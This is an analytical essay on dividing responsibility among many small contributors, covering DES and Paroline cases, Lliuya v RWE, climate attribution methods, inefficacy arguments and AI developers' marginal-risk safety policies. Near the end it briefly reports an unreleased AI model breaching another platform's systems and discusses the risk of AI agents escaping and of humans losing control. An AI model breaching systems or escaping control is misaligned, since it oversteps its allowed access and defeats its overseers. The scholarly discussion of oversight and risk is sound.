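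The pills that harmed a given daughter might all have come from one company, unlike the fibres in a worker's lungs, and the uncertainty was about which one. A company with 10% of the market had roughly a 10% chance of being that company. If 1,000 daughters had equal losses, it would have harmed about 100 of them, and paying a tenth of each of the 1,000 claims costs the same as paying 100 claims in full. Each company therefore pays approximately the right total, although it also pays women harmed by other companies. In 1988 the California court confirmed that each company owed only its own share, because joint liability would have made a company's bill depend on its wealth rather than on how much DES it had sold.

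New York's highest court went further in *Hymowitz v. Eli Lilly* (1989). It used national market shares and held companies liable even if they proved that their pills could not have caused the plaintiff's injury. Each company's payment therefore reflects the danger it created for the public as a whole, rather than the chance that it harmed the woman who is suing. The court admitted that some women would recover less than their full loss because some companies would be missing from the case.

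Market shares work for DES because the pills were similar enough that each company's share of sales was a fair measure of its share of the risk. In *Barker*, Lord Hoffmann thought the method obviously unsuitable for asbestos but saw the same principle in the DES cases, since the drug companies were liable for the chance that they had caused the injury. Handovers of decisions to AI systems are more like asbestos exposures, because they differ so much in size that a company's market share would be a poor guide to its share of the risk.

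### Thousands of contributors

Three months after it applied the but-for test strictly in *Burrage*, the U.S. Supreme Court declined to do so in *Paroline v. United States* (2014). Doyle Paroline had pleaded guilty to possessing images of child sexual abuse, two of which showed a victim known in the case as Amy. Thousands of other people had images of her. She claimed about $3.4 million in losses, mainly lost earnings and treatment costs. A federal statute required courts to order offenders to pay the full amount of a victim's losses.

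Amy would have suffered just as much if Paroline had never seen the two images. The but-for test would therefore have excused him and, by the same reasoning, every other possessor. Justice Kennedy, writing for a majority of five, thought it would be anomalous to turn away someone harmed by many wrongdoers because none of them had caused the harm alone. But he refused to make Paroline pay for all of Amy's losses, since Paroline's part in them was very small. He told trial courts to order a sum that fits the defendant's "relative causal role".

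Courts could begin with the number of people already convicted of contributing to the victim's losses, then estimate how many more would be caught and how many offenders there were altogether. They could also consider how many images the defendant had and whether he had distributed them or helped to produce them. Kennedy described these as rough guides rather than a formula. He wanted the payment to be more than token but not severe.

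These instructions don't specify the most important number, which is how many possessors share the loss. If 1,000 possessors split $3.4 million equally, each owes $3,400, but if 10,000 split it, each owes $340. Nobody knew how many possessors there were, and more people could obtain the images after any judgment.

Chief Justice Roberts, in a dissent that two other justices joined, thought the calculation was impossible. The statute covered only losses that the defendant had caused, and the government could not show what part of Amy's losses came from Paroline's two images. Any figure a judge picked would be arbitrary, which he considered unacceptable in a criminal case. Knowing how many other people had seen the images would not help, because a count of contributors does not measure how much each one contributed. He would have awarded Amy nothing under the statute and left Congress to fix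 it.

Justice Sotomayor dissented for the opposite reason. She agreed that a harm like Amy's couldn't be divided, but concluded that each offender should therefore be liable for all of it, as the four men are for the lost month's wages. She thought a court could protect a poor defendant by letting him pay in instalments. The statute required restitution of the "full amount", and she saw nothing in it telling judges to calculate a share.

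Congress amended the law in 2018. Courts must still set a sum that reflects the offender's relative causal role, but it can't be less than $3,000, regardless of how many other offenders there are.

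## Climate cases: small shares of a global cause

In *Paroline*, the courts had to set one offender's payment without knowing how many others had contributed to the victim's loss. The contributors to climate change are easier to count. Researchers can estimate how much carbon dioxide people have emitted since the industrial revolution and use production records to trace much of it to particular companies. Saúl Luciano Lliuya, a farmer and mountain guide from Huaraz, Peru, relied on such an estimate when he sued the German energy group RWE in 2015.

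Lliuya's house stands about 25 kilometres from Palcacocha, a lake fed by glacial meltwater. In 1941 the lake burst through its natural dam, and the flood killed several thousand people. The lake held 10 to 12 million cubic metres of water at that time and 17.3 million by 2009. The authorities drained it to about 12 million, but in February 2016 it was back up to 17.4 million. Lliuya argued that about 7 million would be safe and that RWE should help pay to lower the water to that level.

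He relied on section 1004 of the German Civil Code, which lets owners act against anyone who interferes with their property, even if the interference is only imminent. As in *Barker*, liability would be proportionate, with RWE paying a share of the cost equal to its share of global emissions.

Lliuya sought a small sum from RWE. According to the law firm CMS's *Hamm Higher Regional Court dismisses Lliuya v RWE climate action*, the work at the lake would have cost around €3.5 million. Lliuya first put RWE's share at 0.47%, or €16,450, and by the end of the case had reduced it to 0.38%, or €13,300. Columbia Law School's *What Lliuya v. RWE Means for Climate Change Loss and Damage Claims* gives roughly €17,000, which is closer to the first figure. Court and expert costs were about €800,000.

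### Two ways of thinking RWE away

The regional court in Essen dismissed the claim in December 2016. It applied the but-for test and found that RWE was not a cause, because the alleged flood danger would exist even if RWE had emitted nothing. The court also reasoned that gases from all emitters mix in the air, so nobody can trace a particular harm to a particular company, and that even a large emitter's share was too small to increase the effects of climate change significantly.

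The appeal court, the Oberlandesgericht Hamm (2025), disagreed with all of this. It used the same but-for test but described the harm differently. Lliuya had claimed that every fraction of a degree makes the glacier melt faster. If so, the danger to his house would have been smaller without RWE's emissions and would not have existed "in its concrete form". The emissions would then be a necessary, though not sufficient, condition of the danger in that form.

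This is the method of describing the harm more finely. It works better for Lliuya than it did for burned property, because the danger to his house can be greater or smaller. On his account, less water would threaten it without RWE's emissions. But the method still makes every emitter a cause, including anyone who has driven a car, so the judges in Hamm needed another way to limit liability.

In 1987 Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected a forest owner's claim over acid rain damage to his trees. The effect of a given factory's fumes depended on the wind, so nobody could say whose fumes had reached which forest. The Oberlandesgericht Hamm drew the opposite conclusion about carbon dioxide, which warms the whole planet wherever it comes from. It reasoned that because emissions mix, every energy producer contributes to the warming, and only the size of each contribution is in question.

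### How small is too small

German law requires adequate causation for liability, which means an act counts only if it significantly raised the risk of the harm in a way that an ideally informed observer could have foreseen. The judges held that from the mid-1960s such an observer in RWE's position could have foreseen that glaciers would melt, and they noted a 1965 report to the US president. Emissions before then would not count. RWE preferred a starting date in the mid-1980s or 1992. The judges left open whether its share would still be significant if they counted only emissions after those later dates.

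The judges refused to set a minimum percentage. They held that a contribution has to be compared with the others, so 0.38% may be significant if nobody contributed much more. According to the study on which Lliuya relied, the world's largest emitter was responsible for less than 3.6% of the total. RWE ranked 23rd of 81 and had contributed about a tenth as much as the largest. Its 0.38% was a share of industrial emissions, and its share of all carbon dioxide emissions was just under 0.24%.

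RWE warned that anyone could then sue anyone else. The judges replied that a claim against a citizen would fail because the citizen's contribution was not significant. They compared RWE's emissions of 164 million tonnes in 2013 with the 10.3 tonnes a year for which an average German is responsible, which is 0.0000000628 of RWE's total.

Comparing shares works here because emitters differ so much in size. If ten thousand firms contributed equally to a harm, a purely comparative test would excuse none of them, because no firm's share is small next to another's. Section 36 of the American Restatement might excuse them all. Anyone deciding which delegation steps are too small to matter would have to choose between these rules, and the choice matters most when the steps are about equal.

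The judgment describes the chain from RWE's power stations to the lake as "almost linear", a phrase commentators sometimes quote. The judges were explaining why RWE had interfered with the property directly, and they meant that each link followed from the last by the laws of physics, without chance events or other people intervening. They contrasted this with earlier cases about mildew, birch pollen and woolly aphids, which had spread between properties largely by chance. They were not using "linear" in the mathematical sense, in which doubling the cause doubles the effect, so the phrase is not a finding that 0.38% of the emissions produced 0.38% of the danger.

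The judges also did not find that the chain existed, because at this stage of a German case a court assumes that the claimant's account is true and asks whether it would justify the claim. RWE disputed the account, pointing to El Niño events, local soot and dust, and the artificial dams at the lake. It also objected that a share of emissions is not the same as a share of causation.

### A one per cent danger

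Lliuya would have a claim if the facts he alleged were true, so the court began to take evidence. It started with the last link in the causal chain, whether a flood seriously threatened his house within the next 30 years. In 2022 judges and experts travelled to Huaraz.

Two court-appointed experts considered an avalanche or rockfall that would send a wave at least 20 metres high across the lake. They estimated that such a wave would occur about once in 3,000 years. If an event happens on average once in T years, the chance that it will happen in the next 30 is

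1 − (1 − 1/T)³⁰,

which is about 1% when T is 3,000. Even then, the water would be no more than 20 centimetres deep at the house and would not endanger the building. The court found that the danger was not imminent and dismissed the claim on 28 May 2025.

Lliuya's experts said that a chance of about 10% should be enough, which corresponds to an event every 300 years. They estimated the danger from rockfalls at over 30%. The court's experts thought their method was unusable because it applied rates from the Alps without analysing local conditions. They said that with corrected data it gave only 5.6% for the rockfall itself, and much less for damage to the house. Lliuya also wanted to multiply the risk by two to four to allow for future warming. The judges thought the experts had already taken warming into account, and that even the multiplied figure would be too low.

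Lliuya pointed out that German judges had once held a drinks company liable for an exploding lemonade bottle, although the chance of an explosion was below 0.1%. The judges in Hamm answered that the company kept producing bottles, so a tiny risk became large over time, while Lliuya's case involved one house and one danger. An organisation that hands many decisions to AI could mistakenly assess each risk separately, as the court did with the house, when the risks accumulate as they did with the bottles.

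The 1% is the chance of a flood from any cause. If climate change accounted for all of that risk and RWE's share was 0.38%, RWE added 38 chances in a million. The figure would be lower if the lake would have been dangerous without climate change. Costello's employer added about four in a million, but it had to pay because she had already died of mesothelioma. A court judging a danger before any harm has happened needs to know the total probability of harm, which a defendant's percentage share doesn't include.

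### What does not bind

The dismissal settles the dispute between Lliuya and RWE. The claim would have failed without the judges' remarks about RWE's responsibility, so those remarks are obiter dicta and not binding, as the law firm Morgan Lewis' *A German Court Goes Green* (2025) points out. Klein and Peters (2025), in *Das Ende der Verantwortungslosigkeit*, an analysis from the side that supported Lliuya's case, call the judgment a precedent. They accept that only decisions of Germany's federal courts bind other courts, but claim that this judgment has the practical influence that lower courts' rulings often have.

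The court refused leave to appeal. CMS notes that Lliuya could still challenge this refusal before the Federal Court of Justice, and reports that the presiding judge thought the case would probably remain the only one of its kind in his lifetime. Noerr, another law firm, expects other courts to decide causation differently because emissions come from so many sources and climate change reinforces itself (*Lliuya v RWE*, 2025). It also points out that a higher regional court in Munich had already treated compliance with emission rules as a defence in a case against the carmaker BMW, while the judges in Hamm held that permits did not protect RWE.

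The judgment is therefore good evidence that a large emitter's small share need not defeat a claim under German property law. No court has tested the rest of Lliuya's causal chain, including the scientific question of whether RWE's emissions contributed to the water in the lake.

### From emissions to shares

To link a company to a local harm, scientists have to estimate the company's emissions, work out how much those emissions changed the climate, and then estimate how much that change contributed to the harm. The 0.38% figure in Lliuya comes from the first step only.

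Even that step depends on a choice about whose emissions to count. If one company mines coal, another burns it and a household uses the electricity, the same tonne of carbon dioxide could be assigned to any of them. Richard Heede's study, the source of Lliuya's figure, assigns emissions to the producers of fossil fuels and cement. The judgment ranked RWE 23rd among the world's emitters, while a study cited by Columbia Law School ranks it 42nd.

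The second step raises the more basic question of how to compare the world with and without an emitter. Researchers can start from today's world and remove the emitter, or start from a world without human emissions and add only that emitter. They can also work out the combined effect of everyone's emissions and divide it in proportion. If the effect is linear, all three methods give the same answer, because each tonne has the same effect wherever it comes in the sequence.

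Trudinger and Enting compared methods of dividing responsibility for warming among countries in *Comparison of Formalisms for Attributing Responsibility for Climate Change* (2005). They were examining Brazil's 1997 proposal, made during the Kyoto Protocol negotiations, to allocate emissions cuts according to each country's responsibility. The countries' shares depend on the method because some steps between emissions and warming are nonlinear.

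A simplified calculation shows how. The extra heat that carbon dioxide traps rises roughly with the logarithm of its concentration:

heat trapped ∝ ln(C/C₀),

where C₀ is the concentration before industrialisation, about 280 parts per million, and C is the concentration now. Take C to be 420, so that people have added 140 parts per million. An emitter responsible for a tenth of the increase added 14 of them.

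If we remove that emitter, the concentration falls from 420 to 406 parts per million, and the extra heat trapped since preindustrial times falls by ln(420/406)/ln(420/280), or 8.4%. If we add only that emitter to the preindustrial air, the concentration rises from 280 to 294, which gives 12.0% of the extra heat. The emitter's share is larger when it is added first than when it is added last because each additional part per million traps less heat when the air already contains more carbon dioxide.

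| Method | Emitter with 10% of the increase | Ten such emitters together | Emitter with 0.38% of the increase | Its part of €3.5 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove one | 8.4% | 84% | 0.31% | €10,900 |
| Divide in proportion | 10% | 100% | 0.38% | €13,300 |
| Add one | 12.0% | 120% | 0.47% | €16,400 |

The last column assumes that the flood danger rises in step with the heat trapped. The match between 0.47% and Lliuya's original figure is a coincidence. For a small emitter, the difference in euros is small, but the shares differ by the same proportion as for a large one. With ten equal emitters, removing them one at a time leaves 16% of the effect unassigned, and adding them one at a time assigns 20% too much. Shares under the proportional method always add up to 100%, as do those under the Shapley value, which averages each contributor's added effect over all the orders in which contributors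 could be added.

As total carbon dioxide emissions grow, the oceans and land absorb a smaller fraction of new emissions, so more of each later tonne stays in the air. This roughly cancels the distortion from the logarithm, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change finds that warming is nearly proportional to the total carbon dioxide people have emitted. Dividing the warming from carbon dioxide in proportion to emissions is therefore a reasonable approximation.

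The third step, from warming to harm, can be much less regular. Suppose a lake floods a valley only when it rises above its dam, and meltwater has raised it far above that level. Removing any one emitter would not stop the flood, and no emitter alone would cause it, so remove-one and add-one both give every emitter a share of zero. Proportional division still gives shares that add up to 100%.

The organisation's twenty simultaneous handovers have this structure, so remove-one and add-one give each handover zero, while proportional division gives each 5%. The 5% would be a defensible share of a bill, but it isn't an estimate of one handover's effect.

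### Heat losses and heatwaves

Callahan and Mankin (2025), in *Carbon Majors and the Scientific Case for Climate Liability*, extended the calculation to economic losses. They took data on the emissions of large fossil fuel companies, including those from burning the fuel the companies sold, and used a simple climate model to estimate how much cooler the world would have been without a given company's emissions. They then translated this difference into changes in extreme heat in each region, and used past data on heat and economic growth to estimate the income each region had lost.

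Emissions linked to Chevron, the largest emitter among the investor-owned companies in one study's data, very likely caused between $791 billion and $3.6 trillion in losses from extreme heat between 1991 and 2020. Tropical regions that had emitted little suffered disproportionately. The upper figure is more than four times the lower, a wide range for a court that must name a sum. The range also covers only the uncertainty within one chain of models. A different rule for dividing the effect, or a different choice about whose emissions to count, could shift the whole range.

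This is a but-for calculation because it removes one company from the actual world. Chevron passes the but-for test because economic losses from heat rise gradually. The calculation estimates how much smaller the world's losses would have been if Chevron's products had stayed in the ground and everyone else's emissions had not changed. The difference would have been smaller if competitors had sold more oil instead.

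In *Systematic Attribution of Heatwaves to the Emissions of Carbon Majors* (2025), Quilcaille and colleagues examined 213 individual heatwaves reported between 2000 and 2023 and the emissions of 180 producers of fossil fuels and cement. They found that global warming had made the median heatwave of 2000–2009 about 20 times more likely, and that of 2010–2019 about 200 times more likely. About a quarter of the heatwaves would have been virtually impossible without climate change. The producers' emissions accounted for about half of the increase in the heatwaves' intensity since 1850–1900.

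The study also found that each producer's emissions alone were enough to make possible between 16 and 53 heatwaves that would have been virtually impossible in a preindustrial climate. These counts can't be shares of the total, because across 180 producers they add up to at least 2,880, and the study covered only 213 heatwaves. The same heatwave appears in many producers' counts because the emissions of any one of them would have been enough to make it possible. Each count measures the effect of adding one producer's emissions to a preindustrial climate. It doesn't show how many fewer heatwaves there would have been without that producer, which depends on the effect of removing its emissions from today's climate.

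Both papers give courts better evidence for the later links in the causal chain than Lliuya had in 2015, but they don't settle which comparison the law requires. A court applying the but-for test needs the remove-one figure, while a court dividing costs will usually want shares that add up to the total.

### International law and the superfund states

The International Court of Justice said in its advisory opinion on climate change of 23 July 2025 that a state that breaks its obligations is responsible for the breach whether or not anyone proves damage, but owes reparation only if there is a "sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between its wrongful act and the injury. The court split causation into two questions: whether climate change caused a given event or trend, and how far the resulting damage can be attributed to a particular state or group of states. It said the second question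 is harder to answer than in a local pollution case but not impossible, and noted that scientists can determine each state's total contribution to global emissions.

The judges left the answer to be worked out case by case and gave no formula for turning a state's emissions into a share of the damage. The opinion is advisory, so it does not require any state to pay, but it is likely to influence other courts.

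Vermont and New York avoided the problem in 2024 by writing proportional division into law. Their climate superfund acts, named after the federal programme that makes polluters pay to clean up toxic sites, apply to companies whose fossil fuels account for more than a billion tonnes of emissions over a set period. No one has to prove that a particular company's fuel caused a particular flood or road repair. Vermont's treasurer estimates what climate change has cost the state, and the state bases each company's bill on its share of emissions.

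New York instead fixed the total at $75 billion and divides it among the responsible companies in proportion to their emissions, so those companies cover all of it. Suppose that a company produced 2% of the world's emissions and that all the responsible companies together produced half. The company would owe 2% of the total if its share were measured against the world's emissions, but under New York's formula it would owe 4%, because the responsible companies also pay for the emitters left out of the division. For those emitters' share, the formula works like joint liability, even though it divides the total proportionately.

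The US Justice Department has gone to court to stop both states from pursuing oil and gas companies, as CMS reports. In another American case, the city and county of Boulder, Colorado, sued the oil companies Suncor and ExxonMobil in 2018 over the local costs of climate change. The Colorado Supreme Court allowed the case to continue in 2025, and the US Supreme Court heard argument in *Suncor v. Boulder* on 5 October 2026. The justices have to decide whether federal law bars local governments from bringing such claims under state law, and whether the Court has jurisdiction at this stage. Neither question is about causation, so if Boulder wins, it will still have to show a Colorado court that the two companies' emissions contributed to its losses, and by how much.

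## Whether it matters to refrain when others would act anyway

An oil company that a city sues over climate damage can answer that if it had left its oil in the ground, a competitor would have sold more. A bank that automates its lending can say the same about its rivals, and so can an AI developer that releases a risky model. If they say it before acting, it becomes an argument about what to do:

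1. The outcome will come about whatever the bank does.
2. The outcome gives the bank a reason to refrain only if refraining would change it.
3. So the outcome gives the bank no reason to refrain.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true. Premise 1 may be true because so many others have already acted that one more makes no difference, or because a rival will take the bank's place.

The argument that refraining makes no difference when others would act anyway covers only reasons that depend on the outcome. Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, points out that someone who joins a group assault violates the victim's rights even if the outcome would have been the same without him. A bank that had promised its customers a human decision would likewise break its promise by automating that decision, whatever its rivals did.

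The argument is troubling because everyone can use it at once. In *Do I Make a Difference?*, Kagan (2011) imagines a village that lives on the fish in a small lake. One extra fish doesn't affect whether the stock recovers, so each villager can take one and truthfully say that it did no harm. If several dozen villagers do this, the fish population crashes. Kagan defends consequentialism, the view that whether an act is right depends on its consequences. He thinks such cases should worry consequentialists, since the overfishing is wrong only because of its consequences, yet the theory seems unable to condemn any villager's part in it.

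### What the group does together

Derek Parfit discussed the best-known example of this kind, the harmless torturers, in his 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*. In Kagan's version, a thousand people each control one switch on a machine that sends current through a victim. Together the switches cause tremendous pain, but each adds too little current for the victim to feel the difference. If 778 people have flipped their switches, the victim is in considerable pain, and would feel the same with 777.

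Parfit rejected premise 2. He held that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone, even if it harms nobody by itself. This is the moral counterpart of a causal test that removes the whole group, and it has the same difficulty of deciding who belongs to the group.

Another difficulty Kagan raises is how a group's duty bears on a member who has to decide alone. Suppose nineteen of the organisation's managers have irrevocably handed over their sign-offs and the twentieth is deciding about hers. The twenty together had good reason to keep their sign-offs. But keeping hers now would not restore control, and it might slow down the payments she approves. The group's duty conflicts with her own reasons, and appealing to the group doesn't settle which should prevail.

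Kagan objects to treating each person as responsible for an equal share of the result, because such a share "tells us nothing about whether or not my act actually makes a difference". In a counterexample he takes from Parfit, five people save 25 lives, although four of them would have been enough. If each counts as saving five, the fifth person should stay with the group rather than save one other person who will otherwise die. But if he left, the four would still save all 25 and he would save one more. A manager who treated her 5% share of the organisation's loss as the damage she could prevent by refusing would make the same mistake.

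*When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020) points out that the best arguments against bothering to act alone often apply to people acting together as well. If six of the twenty managers refuse together, the organisation still hands over fourteen sign-offs and loses control, so the six have no more effect than one would. The conflict between what is good for each and what is good for all arises only when a seventh manager could join them, because seven refusals would prevent the loss of control.

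### The chance of making the difference

Kagan himself denies premise 1. The villager knows only that the outcome will probably be the same whatever he does, and a small chance of causing a large harm may be reason enough to refrain.

His main example is a butcher who orders a new crate of 25 chickens whenever he has sold 25. Most purchases have no effect on the number of chickens that farmers raise and kill, but one in 25 triggers an order for 25 more. A customer who doesn't know how many the butcher has sold therefore has a 1/25 chance of adding 25 chickens, which is one chicken on average. The size of the crate drops out of the calculation. If the butcher orders T chickens at a time, the expected effect is

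(1/T) × T = 1.

If n people act, their acts together do harm B, and each act is equally likely to be the one that triggers it, then each has an expected harm of B/n. This is the same amount as the equal share that Kagan rejected, but here it measures harm the act might cause. If the acts together do less good than harm, each has a negative expected value, and a consequentialist can condemn it.

This doesn't obviously help with the torture machine, where no switch seems to trigger anything the victim can feel. Kagan thinks cases like this must contain triggers too. Budolfson notes that the philosopher Julia Nefsky has raised important objections to that claim, but he himself objects that the calculation fails even if every case has a trigger.

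He imagines a man called Richard who prints 20,000 paper T-shirts at the start of every month. Richard has always sold between 14,000 and 16,000 and sells the rest to a neighbour, who burns them in his stove. If he ever sells more than 18,000 in a month, he will print 25,000 the next month. One purchase could therefore make him print 5,000 extra shirts. But a purchase would add one shirt on average only if it had a 1 in 5,000 chance of taking sales past 18,000. Given Richard's sales figures, the chance is far smaller, so the expected effect of buying a shirt is close to zero.

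The chance that one purchase makes a difference depends on how far sales are from the tipping point. Kagan puts this chance at 1/n by assuming that we know nothing about that distance, but Budolfson argues that we usually know something. Shops and wholesalers reliably have some meat left over, and even a small surplus is enough to absorb one customer's decision. Budolfson argues similarly that when one household turns off its lights, the effect is too small for power companies to measure.

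The disagreement depends on what is known about the threshold, the number of sign-offs an organisation must hand over to lose control. Suppose it has already handed over nineteen, and every threshold from 1 to 20 is equally likely. The twentieth handover makes the difference only if the threshold is exactly 20, so it adds 1/20, or 5 percentage points, to the probability that the organisation loses control. If everyone knows that the threshold is 14, the organisation has already lost control and the same handover adds nothing.

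Kulveit and colleagues treat the location of such thresholds in gradual disempowerment as an open research question, so nobody has anything like Richard's sales figures. Without such data, we can't be confident that a single step has zero chance of crossing a threshold. Nor can we simply put the chance at 1/n, because that further assumes the probability is spread evenly over all the possible thresholds.

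Uncertainty about the threshold also doesn't answer a bank that expects a rival to replace it if it refuses. Suppose that in the first version of the example, there is a 90% chance that a competing department will sign off if the twentieth manager refuses. Her refusal then matters only in the other 10% of cases, so it lowers the risk by 1/200 instead of 1/20. Kagan's reply still gives her a reason to refuse, but one a tenth as strong, and if the replacement is certain, it gives her none.

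Budolfson also warns against relying on expected effects alone. Suppose factory farmers deliberately bred more animals and wasted more meat so that no customer's purchase could make a difference. If only expected effects counted, the extra suffering they inflicted would make it acceptable to buy their meat. An organisation could similarly excuse its twentieth handover by first making sure it was well past the threshold.

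### Helping without making the difference

Nefsky rejects premise 2 without appealing to groups. In *Featured Philosop-her*, Nefsky (2016) describes people who vote for Hillary Clinton thinking that their votes make real progress towards her victory, without supposing that any one vote will decide the election. If challenged, they may fall back on other justifications, such as expressing support or doing their duty as citizens, but Nefsky thinks their original view was right.

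Julia Nefsky's 2017 article *How You Can Help, Without Making a Difference* argues that an act can help to bring about an outcome as long as the outcome might still fail to occur, at least partly because too few people act in that way. A vote cast while the result is still undecided can help, even if the candidate goes on to win by thousands.

On this view, a manager who keeps her sign-off while the others are still deciding can help preserve control, even if only three of them end up joining her. She can't help if fourteen sign-offs have already been permanently lost. A bank that refuses to automate can help keep humans in charge of lending if other banks might refuse too, but not if they are certain to automate. This view therefore answers the argument only while the outcome is still open.

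Fanciullo, in *What is the point of helping?*, doubts that Nefsky's account works even then. He argues that it has problematic results in some cases, which may mean that we never have a reason to help. He also argues that any reasons we have to act without making a difference can't be the ones Nefsky identifies. Nye (2024) accepts that there are reasons to contribute but thinks their strength should be proportional to the expected benefit, even if we describe the contribution as helping. If he is right, a bank that wants to know how much it should sacrifice to help must again use Kagan's calculation, which faces Budolfson's objection.

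### Marginal risk in the AI companies' policies

AI developers have written versions of the replacement argument into their safety policies. They frame it in terms of marginal risk, the risk a company's model adds to what other companies' models already pose. These policies concern dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI that automates AI research. They show how companies reason about one another's conduct but don't cover a bank's decision to automate its lending.

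OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) commits the company to strong safeguards before it releases a model that crosses a "High" capability threshold, such as one that could help novices make known biological weapons. OpenAI wrote that if another developer released an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards, this could raise the baseline risk in the world and limit how far OpenAI's own safeguards could reduce it. If OpenAI can rigorously confirm that this has happened, it may adjust the safeguards it requires, provided it assesses that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announces the change publicly, and keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

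Budolfson could hardly object to the requirement to confirm what a rival has done, since it rules out lowering safeguards merely because a rival might release something. Fortune (2025) reported that the provision drew criticism, including from Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced AI. OpenAI was rewriting the whole framework by August 2026, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

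Anthropic went further in February 2026. Its earlier policy had committed it to pause training more powerful models if it could not keep up with the necessary safety measures, whatever other companies did. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaced this commitment with plans that the company expects to carry out regardless of its rivals and more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it can't commit to following alone.

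Anthropic's stated reason is "a collective action problem". If one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. This is a stronger claim than premise 1, because the bank argues that refraining would change nothing, while Anthropic argues that it could make the world less safe. The company added that the situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for, so the new policy rests partly on a forecast.

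Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons in its announcement. Its tests could not show clearly whether models had crossed the old policy's thresholds, which made it hard to persuade others to act. Governments had moved slowly and were prioritising competitiveness and growth. Anthropic also thought some safeguards for more capable models might be impossible for one company, citing a RAND report that the highest standard of security against theft is "currently not possible". An executive told *TIME* that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead" (quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*).

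The new policy has procedures for decisions that rely on marginal risk. If Anthropic judges that the industry's risk is high and justifies going ahead partly on the grounds that other companies' systems are just as dangerous, it must publish a report that compares the company with its competitors and describes the benefits of continuing and its efforts to get regulators to act. If that argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps to oversee Anthropic, must both approve the report. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add relatively little to the total.

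Critics concentrated on the lost commitment. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI said its initial reaction was "rather negative", although it stressed that Anthropic had not lowered any existing safeguard. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company was basically giving up on hard commitments and would now release models whenever its own arguments seemed reasonable to it. He credited the company for admitting this openly instead of silently breaking its old promise. The latest wording is slightly firmer. In version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from July 2026, Anthropic says it would "strongly consider pausing" in situations that its specific commitments don't cover.

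An empirical weakness of Anthropic's argument is that any developer that considers itself more careful than its rivals can use it, and they can't all be right. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the conclusion. Approval by its board and trust is some protection against wishful thinking, though both belong to the company.

### How every company can be right

Suppose there are five developers, and the chance of a catastrophe is 1% if all of them protect their models well and 10% if at least one does not. All five release poorly protected models. Each can correctly say that the chance would still have been 10% if it alone had protected its models well, but together they raised the chance from 1% to 10%.

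Anthropic defines a marginal risk analysis as one that takes into account the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". A single developer cannot avoid the risks that other companies pose, but the five developers together could avoid all of them. If each applies this definition and takes the other four as fixed, none of them considers the nine percentage points that they add jointly.

OpenAI's first condition doesn't prevent a similar result. Suppose a rival's release has already raised the risk to 10%, and OpenAI and four other developers each relax their safeguards in response. Each change adds 0.8 percentage points, and each company considers an increase of less than one point not meaningful. If the effects simply add up, the risk rises to 14%, although no company has meaningfully increased it by its own standard. The third condition, to stay more protective than the rival, stops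 the companies from undercutting one another indefinitely, but it still lets each of them lower its safeguards almost to the level of the most careless developer.

Anthropic's forecast could also be self-fulfilling. If each developer carries on because it expects the others to, they will all turn out to be right, but premise 1 will be true of every company only because every company believes it. The second gunman is different, because he had already decided to fire if the first did not.

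The replacement argument is also much weaker when the danger comes from a company's own system during development. In 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Free Press Journal reports that OpenAI paused one type of training for two weeks, kept its largest planned training run on hold, and suspended other work until it met a tougher security standard. The pause reduced the risk that OpenAI's own agents would escape, which no rival was about to create in its place, so OpenAI had a reason to refrain even if everyone else carried on.

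### Conditional commitments

If developers' decisions depend on one another, a company can try to change what the others will do by promising to refrain if they also refrain. If they make the same promise, their restraint depends on the company's, and premise 1 is no longer true.

The twenty managers could make such a promise before any of them hands over a sign-off. Each one who signs agrees to keep her sign-off if at least seven managers sign. If only five sign, the promise binds nobody, and they lose nothing by signing. If exactly seven sign, the organisation hands over thirteen sign-offs and keeps control. Each of the seven signatures is necessary, because without it the other six managers would be released from their promises.

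If ten managers sign, the organisation again keeps control, but no single signature is necessary, so each manager can reason that the other nine are enough. The managers could prevent this by requiring all ten signatures, but then any one of them could undo the agreement by withdrawing.

Anthropic's policy commits the company to delay in two situations. If it has clear evidence that it is well ahead in building a highly capable model, it will delay development as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make strong arguments of that kind, it will delay as needed until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

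The second commitment resembles the version with ten compulsory signatures, since a single careless competitor releases Anthropic from it. It also applies only after the others have acted. If every developer adopted the same commitment and none had a clear lead, they could all go ahead without adequate safeguards and none would break its promise. Anthropic describes the commitments as "necessarily high-level and limited" and expects to often lack the information to know whether they apply. A third commitment, to make a significant effort to match a competitor's better and affordable safeguards, requires no delay.

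Promises like these work only if each company can find out what the others are doing. Under its policy, Anthropic must publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months. If a report covers highly capable models and the public version leaves out important information, at least one outside reviewer must see a fuller version and publish an assessment. Doing this doesn't slow anyone down, but if every developer did it, an agreement to slow down would be more workable, because each company could better judge whether its rivals had met the conditions of its own promise.

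Anthropic thinks the best solution is for third parties to oversee every relevant developer, with countries aligning their rules. A binding rule removes the need for promises, and it can be enforced against a company that would never have made one. Promises and rules are both easier when the group is small. A handful of companies build the most capable models, and inspectors could visit all of them. For gradual disempowerment, the relevant group includes every bank, ministry and employer that might hand over a decision to AI, and most of them cannot know what the others have already handed over.

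## The arithmetic of dividing a probability among steps

Suppose an organisation knew how likely everyone else was to hand decisions over to AI. It could then calculate the total probability that people will lose control, and might still want to divide that total among the steps that could lead there. A small model shows what this division involves when no information is missing.

Three steps, A, B and C, each happen with probability 0.5, independently of one another. People lose control if at least two of the steps happen. The eight possible combinations are equally likely, and people lose control in four of them: only A and B, only A and C, only B and C, and all three. The total probability of losing control is therefore 0.5.

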